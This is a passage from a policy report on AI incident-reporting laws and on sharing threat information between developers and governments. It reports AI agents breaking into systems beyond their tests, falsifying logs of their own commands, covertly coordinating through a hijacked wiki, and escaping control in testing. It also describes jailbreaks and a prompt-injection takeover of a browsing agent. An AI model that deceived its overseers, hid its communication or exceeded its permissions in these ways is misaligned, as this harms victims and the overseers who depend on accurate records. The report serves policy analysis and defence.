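In the second version, the exception for tests probably does not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the developer would still decide for itself whether the falsified log showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and would have good reason to decide that it did not.

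The states require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The first EU report must also cover the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the developer's response. The developer can leave an item blank if it says it doesn't yet know the answer, which partly addresses the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines.

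While a case is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, so the next report would be due by 3 April. If the developer finished its repairs on 20 April, its final report would be due by 19 June. That report must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns, such as data on near misses.

None of the three reporting duties requires the developer to warn the hospital, though other laws, such as those on data protection, might. If the hospital had noticed nothing itself, it could still be unaware of the incident after the developer had met every deadline in the table.

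### What the duties have produced

California's emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 2028, so neither state has yet had to publish any figures. The code does not require the EU's AI Office to publish anything about the reports it receives.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under the state's law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He was probably right on the facts then public, since nobody had died or been injured.

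Later that month, however, METR reported that some of the agents had falsified records of their own commands. The falsification brings the case closer to the law's fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI could answer that what METR saw was small in scale and did not make a catastrophe more likely. It is not publicly known whether the state looked at the question again.

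At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that no company had met the threshold for a report when the law passed, so an absence of reports could just mean the threshold is high. An earlier dispute, in February, was over a model release, and OpenAI denied breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

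The break-ins have changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company now wants a stricter version of the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face case. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have uncovered the warning signs inside OpenAI but could easily have missed signs that appeared over a few weeks.

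The EU did receive a report on a case that fell outside California's law. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not give the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

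It is also unclear which of the code's deadlines applied to OpenAI, which has signed it. Its agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown measurable harm. If taking over the site was a serious cyber attack, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. If it was only a malfunction, there may have been no deadline. Other developers can probably learn more from the wiki case than from many thefts, because it shows how isolated agents can find a way to communicate.

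Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv pointed out that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

There is also a dispute over whether the reporting duties cover models that a developer has not released. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal research only. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. The code supports a broad reading, because its signatories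 promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". But the code is voluntary, and a court would have to decide whether the Act itself covers unreleased models.

The AI Office can question developers without waiting for them to decide that an incident was serious. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers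 dispute whether the Act covers these cases.

### What comes back to other defenders

All three systems mainly collect information. California may pass reports to its legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and New York may pass them to other government bodies. Neither law requires the state to warn the victim, other developers or organisations with the same weakness, and anonymised yearly totals would come too late to stop an attack.

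California is well placed to do more because its reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center at Cal OES, which handles cyber threats for the state. The center could remove the developer's name and send hospitals a description of the flaw. New York could go further through regulation. Its law, which has not yet taken effect, lets the office consider rules on "sharing plans and protocols" after an incident.

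The EU code lets a developer recommend what the authorities should do. In the invented case, the developer could ask the AI Office to alert other hospitals that use the same booking software. The code does not require the office to follow the recommendation or tell the developer what it did. The office does have people who could understand such a request. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 of the office's staff work on AI safety, most with technical backgrounds.

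Europe has a faster route for ordinary cyber attacks. Under a separate law, the NIS2 directive, a hospital or power company must send its national authority or incident response team an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. If the incident affects several EU countries, the authorities must inform the other affected countries, and the national teams exchange technical details through a common network. This route would work well if the French hospital detected the agent itself. If only the developer knew, the AI Office would first have to pass the warning to one of those teams.

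In Asia and the Pacific, national response teams exchange warnings and hold joint exercises through APCERT, a regional association. Like the European network, it deals with computer attacks in general. Its members can report a malicious network address or a software flaw whether or not an AI agent was involved, but when one was, they rarely know what prompts and permissions it had.

### The Five Eyes guidance

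The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have shared intelligence for decades, mostly in secret. On 1 May 2026, agencies from all five published joint guidance on AI agents. The signatories were the Australian Signals Directorate, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the American agencies CISA and the NSA.

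They mainly advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They warn of excessive permissions, insecure set-up, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected agents, and decisions that nobody can trace. In one of their invented cases, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The company is slow to notice because the activity in its logs looks like a trusted agent doing its job.

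A list of hostile addresses would not help much in such a case, because the harmful actions come from inside the company. The agencies instead recommend giving each agent its own verifiable identity, checking what it reports against other system logs, and preventing it from writing to those logs. METR later found that agents had falsified some of their records, which makes the last recommendation look especially sensible.

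The agencies acknowledge that threat intelligence on agents is immature. They write that industry reports focus on the misuse of AI platforms, while catalogues such as ATLAS focus on weaknesses in language models, so some attacks unique to agents may be missing from both. They advise organisations to compile threat information with developers and governments, agree on common terms and share test results.

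But the guidance creates no new reporting address, record format or deadline. It cites CISA's January 2025 playbook as an example of how to collaborate, though the playbook fits attacks on agents much better than break-ins by agents. A Canadian company with a hijacked agent would therefore still contact its own national agency, and could not count on a warning reaching companies in the other four countries.

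Officials from two of the signatories want better exchange with companies. Stephanie Crowe of the Australian Signals Directorate said that companies often give governments information and never hear whether it was useful. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge*, Australia has worked on giving feedback and on legislation that limits the use of shared information to security purposes. David Imbordino of the NSA wanted the government to share findings even when it is less confident in them, because attacks now move so fast.

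Imbordino's approach would suit investigators better than automated blocking, and each warning would need a clear statement of confidence.

### Exchange between national AI institutes

Government AI institutes mostly exchange methods for testing models, not intelligence about attackers. The UK AI Security Institute works closely with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the American centre had tested ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. The testers combined two software flaws with a prompt injection and took over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

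That is faster than most reporting deadlines in the three laws require, and the fix protected users in every country. The case was also easy, because the testers knew exactly what they had done and whom to tell, and no victim or criminal was involved.

A wider network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025 it published joint tests of agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on hacking. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

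Joint tests can still help defenders. For example, another institute could test models from its own country's developers in the scenario where the UK institute's test agent attacked a real software project.

The institutes also depend on developers for access to models. By May 2026, OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to provide its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Without access, a regulator cannot check how serious a reported weakness is.

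### What blocks wider exchange

Classification is the oldest barrier. Intelligence services usually share secrets on the condition that the recipient does not pass them on without the originator's permission. Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted message that a gang is using agents against European ports, and tells its British partner. Before the British agency can warn the port of Rotterdam, it has to ask the NSA, and the two must agree on a version that protects the source. Even if a standard procedure keeps the delay short, the warning may come too late, because an attack by agents may last only a weekend.

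Export controls affect a narrower range of material. About 40 countries coordinate these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers tools for producing and delivering "intrusion software" and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. Since 2017 it has exempted knowledge exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. Sharing a hostile address or an ordinary warning should therefore not require a licence. Sharing a complete attack platform recovered from a criminal's server still might, and a cautious lawyer may delay even exempt material.

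The reporting laws create another barrier, because an official who holds a developer's confidential report may worry that a foreign partner will leak trade secrets from it or use it to punish the developer. Governments also define incidents differently, so one may record an incident that another does not. In draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) plans to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's common reporting framework wherever possible. That would make cases easier to compare across borders, but it would not authorize officials to share the reports.

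Rivalry with China is the hardest barrier to remove. China does not belong to the network of institutes. American developers accuse Chinese companies of copying their models and Chinese state groups of using agents for espionage. Telling Chinese officials how investigators found the accounts used for this could therefore help attackers avoid detection. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days. A foreign company that tells a Chinese supplier about a flaw must therefore expect the government to learn of it, perhaps before a fix is ready.

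Some warnings could still cross this divide. China's national response team belongs to APCERT, as do teams from Japan and Australia. If an American developer's test agent broke into a university server in Shanghai, the developer could send the Chinese team the server's address, the time of the break-in and a description of the flaw. The university could then repair its server, and the developer would not have to reveal its model's design, a secret source or a method of catching spies. But the developer would have to admit to a foreign government that its agent had broken in. OpenAI took at least 29 days to make such an admission even to Australia, a close American ally.

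## What sharing costs and when it is worth it

Sharing a warning can help attackers, expose customers' data, harm innocent people, waste defenders' time or lead to a penalty for the developer. These are better reasons for a developer to withhold a warning than embarrassment, which is a poor one.

### What attackers learn

Publishing a description of an attack can help other attackers copy it. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote an attack that could make a fake bank website look genuine. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the flaw had a patch by 22 May, but the company held back its full technical analysis for some weeks. It generally waits to publish such details until users have had time to install a patch.

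The best reply is that this kind of secrecy doesn't last. Fortune (2026) reported in April that AI can now find and exploit flaws so fast that defenders may have little time to patch them. Attackers can also study a patch to work out what it fixed. Once a patch has been out for a few weeks, secrecy mostly hurts defenders who want to check whether anyone used the flaw against them. The case for secrecy is much stronger before a patch exists.

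Prompt injection has no general patch, so developers can't wait for one before sharing information about an attack. They can, however, publish a rule that detects the attack from the agent's behaviour and leave out the wording that caused it.

Attackers can also learn from an alert that they have been detected, as they may have from Anthropic's first bans during the 2025 espionage campaign. But moving to other accounts or another model takes them time and money.

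The danger is greater when intruders are already inside a network, because they may delete logs or publish stolen files before the victim can lock them out. In the invented hospital case, developer A could call the two hospitals that the thieves had entered and agree on a time for them to cut off access. Developer A would close the thieves' accounts at the same time and then warn the other 38 hospitals. Delaying that warning by a few hours is reasonable, but if it took several days, the thieves could steal another hospital's records.

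### Customers' data and mistaken suspicion

A developer has to keep records to find misuse, and governments may later ask for them. Anthropic requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be stored for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledged that this policy had "real costs for us with customers". Anthropic has also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.

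A developer can usually describe a pattern of misuse without including honest customers' names or prompts, and the law limits what else it may share. But even after removing names from a report, the developer still holds the original records, and a court could order it to produce them. Storing those records therefore affects every customer's privacy, even though only a few customers ever appear in a report.

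Sharing a mistaken suspicion can harm a person or company. In spring 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a report that officials suspected a South Korean telecommunications firm of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which said there was "no basis" for linking it with China.

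The evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspicion was justified. If it was wrong, a telephone company lost a tool for repairing its network and suffered damage to its reputation. The government can reply that waiting for proof might have given a hostile state a powerful hacking tool. A temporary suspension would meet that concern, as long as the company could learn the general reason, respond to it and have someone other than the accuser review the decision.

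### Reports that nobody has time to check

Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of Anthropic's Mythos models to find and fix flaws, shows how a well-intentioned project can produce too many reports. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of the reported flaws the model rated high or critical. They judged about 62% to be that serious, 28% to be real but less serious, and 9% to be false alarms.

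Even accurate reports take work. Serious flaws that the model found took two weeks on average to patch, and some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

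The count of fixes is probably too low. Anthropic said in May that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and that many reports were still recent. By November, the recency of the reports was a much weaker explanation, because Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September while adding nearly 12,000 findings. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 numbered flaws it traced to Anthropic, so either defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time or most of them mattered little.

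Reports about attackers can pile up, as customers of threat feeds have already found. The best remedy is for the sender to check the reports first, remove duplicates and put any that involve an active attack at the top. Sending fewer reports would also help, though the sender might drop a weak report that another company's records would have confirmed.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

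On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

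On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials gave their side to Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) and Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave his on X, according to Tom's Hardware (*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Anthropic's side comes from its own statements and from unnamed people close to the company.

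| Point in dispute | Government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | It opened up the more advanced model's full hacking abilities | It exposed a few minor, known flaws that other models could also find |
| The warning | Officials spoke with the company for hours, starting early on Friday | Officials called at 1 pm, gave it 90 minutes and did not explain the threat |
| The response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything |

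Later evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was. In one case the researchers got Fable 5 to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government had seen Amazon's report and could repeat the test. Who said what on 12 June is harder to settle, because all the accounts come from people with a stake in the dispute.

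There were probably other reasons for the order besides the jailbreak. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Reuters report relayed by DW. Anthropic also promised to give officials its threat intelligence reports before publication, so the order led to at least a promise of more sharing with the government.

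The government's response may discourage sharing elsewhere. Amazon had told the developer first, as security researchers normally do, yet a second conversation led to the withdrawal of both models. A company that finds the next jailbreak may hesitate to mention it to officials, or may be tempted to use it against a competitor. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Because the government did not publish the order or its reasons, other developers could not tell which findings would bring the same response. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* also raised this problem.

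Anthropic's proposed solution is a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability if eight other models could do the same. The scale could shorten such arguments, but the companies drafting it sell models, and it would not bind the Commerce Department.

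### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

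Lawyers advise silence because information a company gives investigators can become part of the case against it. The complaint against OpenAI, for example, alleges that the company recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit appeared to "single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). That complaint has some merit, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models. A company that disclosed less might have given the state less evidence to use against it.

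Yet the state is suing mainly over how OpenAI ran its tests and what it told the public, and it wants more disclosure. OpenAI had publicly described only 21 cases by late October, though it and the state may define a case differently. Staying silent might not have protected OpenAI either, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order repayment of losses and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant found responsible. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of customers misled. An order to stop the practices might matter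 more than either sum if it restricted how OpenAI tests its models.

The law could make reporting less risky without excusing the conduct reported. A state could promise not to use a report as evidence in a civil case if it is complete and made promptly, but remain free to prove the same facts from server logs and witnesses. Developers would then benefit from reporting early, and victims could still sue.

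### A few defenders first

Project Glasswing is a large test of helping a few defenders before everyone else. Anthropic started it in April 2026 with about 50 organisations, including Amazon and Microsoft, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In the first month, the group found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

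These results support starting with organisations that can repair widely used software, since one fix to Firefox also protects people with no connection to Glasswing. But the first group had few members from power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, many of them in those industries. Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, so an organisation that joined late might have little of the head start left.

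Limiting access to a small circle also failed to keep others out. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the programme. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group was reportedly not using the model for cyberattacks. The group gained access to the model but not to the partners' lists of unpatched flaws, whose leak could have done more immediate damage. Still, more people could cause a leak than a list of 50 trusted members suggests, because members and developers all have staff and suppliers.

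By October, Glasswing had verified at least 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic was offering versions of Claude with fewer safeguards to additional vetted security teams, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The total is larger than VulnCheck's, probably because it includes flaws that partners found in their own software. The head start was most useful to companies that could fix their own code, and much less useful to volunteer projects whose maintainers had no spare time.

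### When a wider circle stops paying

Suppose a developer learns of a new way to attack file-transfer servers and wants to warn hospitals before a patch is ready. The developer starts with the hospitals that would benefit most. Warning the first one prevents $100,000 in expected losses, and each later warning prevents 5% less than the one before. Each hospital warned has an independent 1% chance of leaking the details, and a leak would let attackers do $2 million of damage.

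For n hospitals, the total savings are $2 million × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), and the expected loss from a leak is $2 million × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). Subtracting the loss from the savings gives the net benefit:

| Hospitals warned | Savings | Chance of a leak | Expected loss from a leak | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.80 million | 10% | $0.19 million | $0.61 million |
| 40 | $1.74 million | 33% | $0.66 million | $1.08 million |
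| 100 | $1.99 million | 63% | $1.27 million | $0.72 million |
| 200 | $2.00 million | 87% | $1.73 million | $0.27 million |

The net benefit is highest at 40 hospitals. The fortieth adds roughly $13,500 to both the savings and the expected loss, and every hospital after that adds more to the expected loss than to the savings.

It makes sense to stop before warning every hospital only because the later ones benefit less. Each new recipient adds less to the chance of a leak than the one before, since a company that has already told 200 organisations has little secrecy left to protect. If all the hospitals benefited equally, the best choice would therefore be to warn either none of them or all of them.

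How many hospitals the developer should warn also depends on what the warning contains. If removing the attack code cut the damage from a leak to $200,000 without making the warning less useful, the developer should warn 95 hospitals instead of 40. Once most hospitals have a patch, a leak does less harm and the developer can publish.

Real decisions are harder because nobody knows these numbers in advance and several hospitals may share one careless supplier. Ranking hospitals by the money a warning saves would put small clinics last, even though they may be the least able to notice an attack themselves. A developer could correct for this by weighting patients' safety more heavily than financial losses.

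### How experts ranked information sharing

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which kinds of work would do most for AI security. They then refined the results in a workshop with experts from several sectors. Participants ranked the priorities separately for importance and cost-effectiveness.

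Information and incident sharing ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, but sixth for cost-effectiveness. A public library of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness, and incident response plans ranked third. The library's higher rank makes sense because one organisation can build it, while a sharing system needs many organisations to trust each other and keep contributing.

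The rankings are the judgement of a fairly small group, not a measurement of what sharing has achieved, and they don't show how far apart the priorities were. Three of the researchers also had a commercial interest, because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing and helped design the study. Standards for such testing came second on cost-effectiveness. The paper disclosed this interest and was independently reviewed at RAND, a research organisation. The ranking of information sharing is less open to suspicion, because the paper did not list it among the recommendations directly aligned with Irregular's services.

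### What delay, redaction, anonymity and intermediaries can do

Delaying disclosure is most useful while someone is preparing a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown software flaws, will publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if no patch exists, and will cut this to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). A fixed date stops a software maker from keeping a flaw secret indefinitely. But if a patch took two weeks, the average for serious Glasswing flaws, users would have only about 16 days to install it before a 30-day limit expired. There is much less reason to delay a private warning to someone whose system an agent has already entered.

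Redaction reduces the harm from a leak and protects customers, as the hospital calculation shows. It can also hide the sender's mistakes, which is one reason California objected to OpenAI's redacted messages. An independent investigator who saw the full version could confirm that the redacted parts concerned customers and not the developer's failures.

Anonymous reporting suits hospitals better than AI developers. There are thousands of hospitals, so a report without a name reveals little about which one it came from. Only a handful of companies run tests with a thousand agents, so most people in the industry would have known that a report on the Hugging Face attack was about OpenAI, even if it had omitted the company's name.

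A trusted intermediary could keep the name but withhold it from other members, answer their questions and check reports before sending them out. Glasswing already uses six outside security firms for some of this checking, though the backlog shows that intermediaries can run out of staff too. The June dispute is a stronger reason to have an intermediary. If an independent team had tried Amazon's technique on older models before Commerce acted, officials could have known on 12 June what Anthropic's tests later found. The fusion center that Hersman proposes could run such tests. Developers would still need officials to promise that they would normally wait for the results before ordering a withdrawal, except when attacks are already under way.
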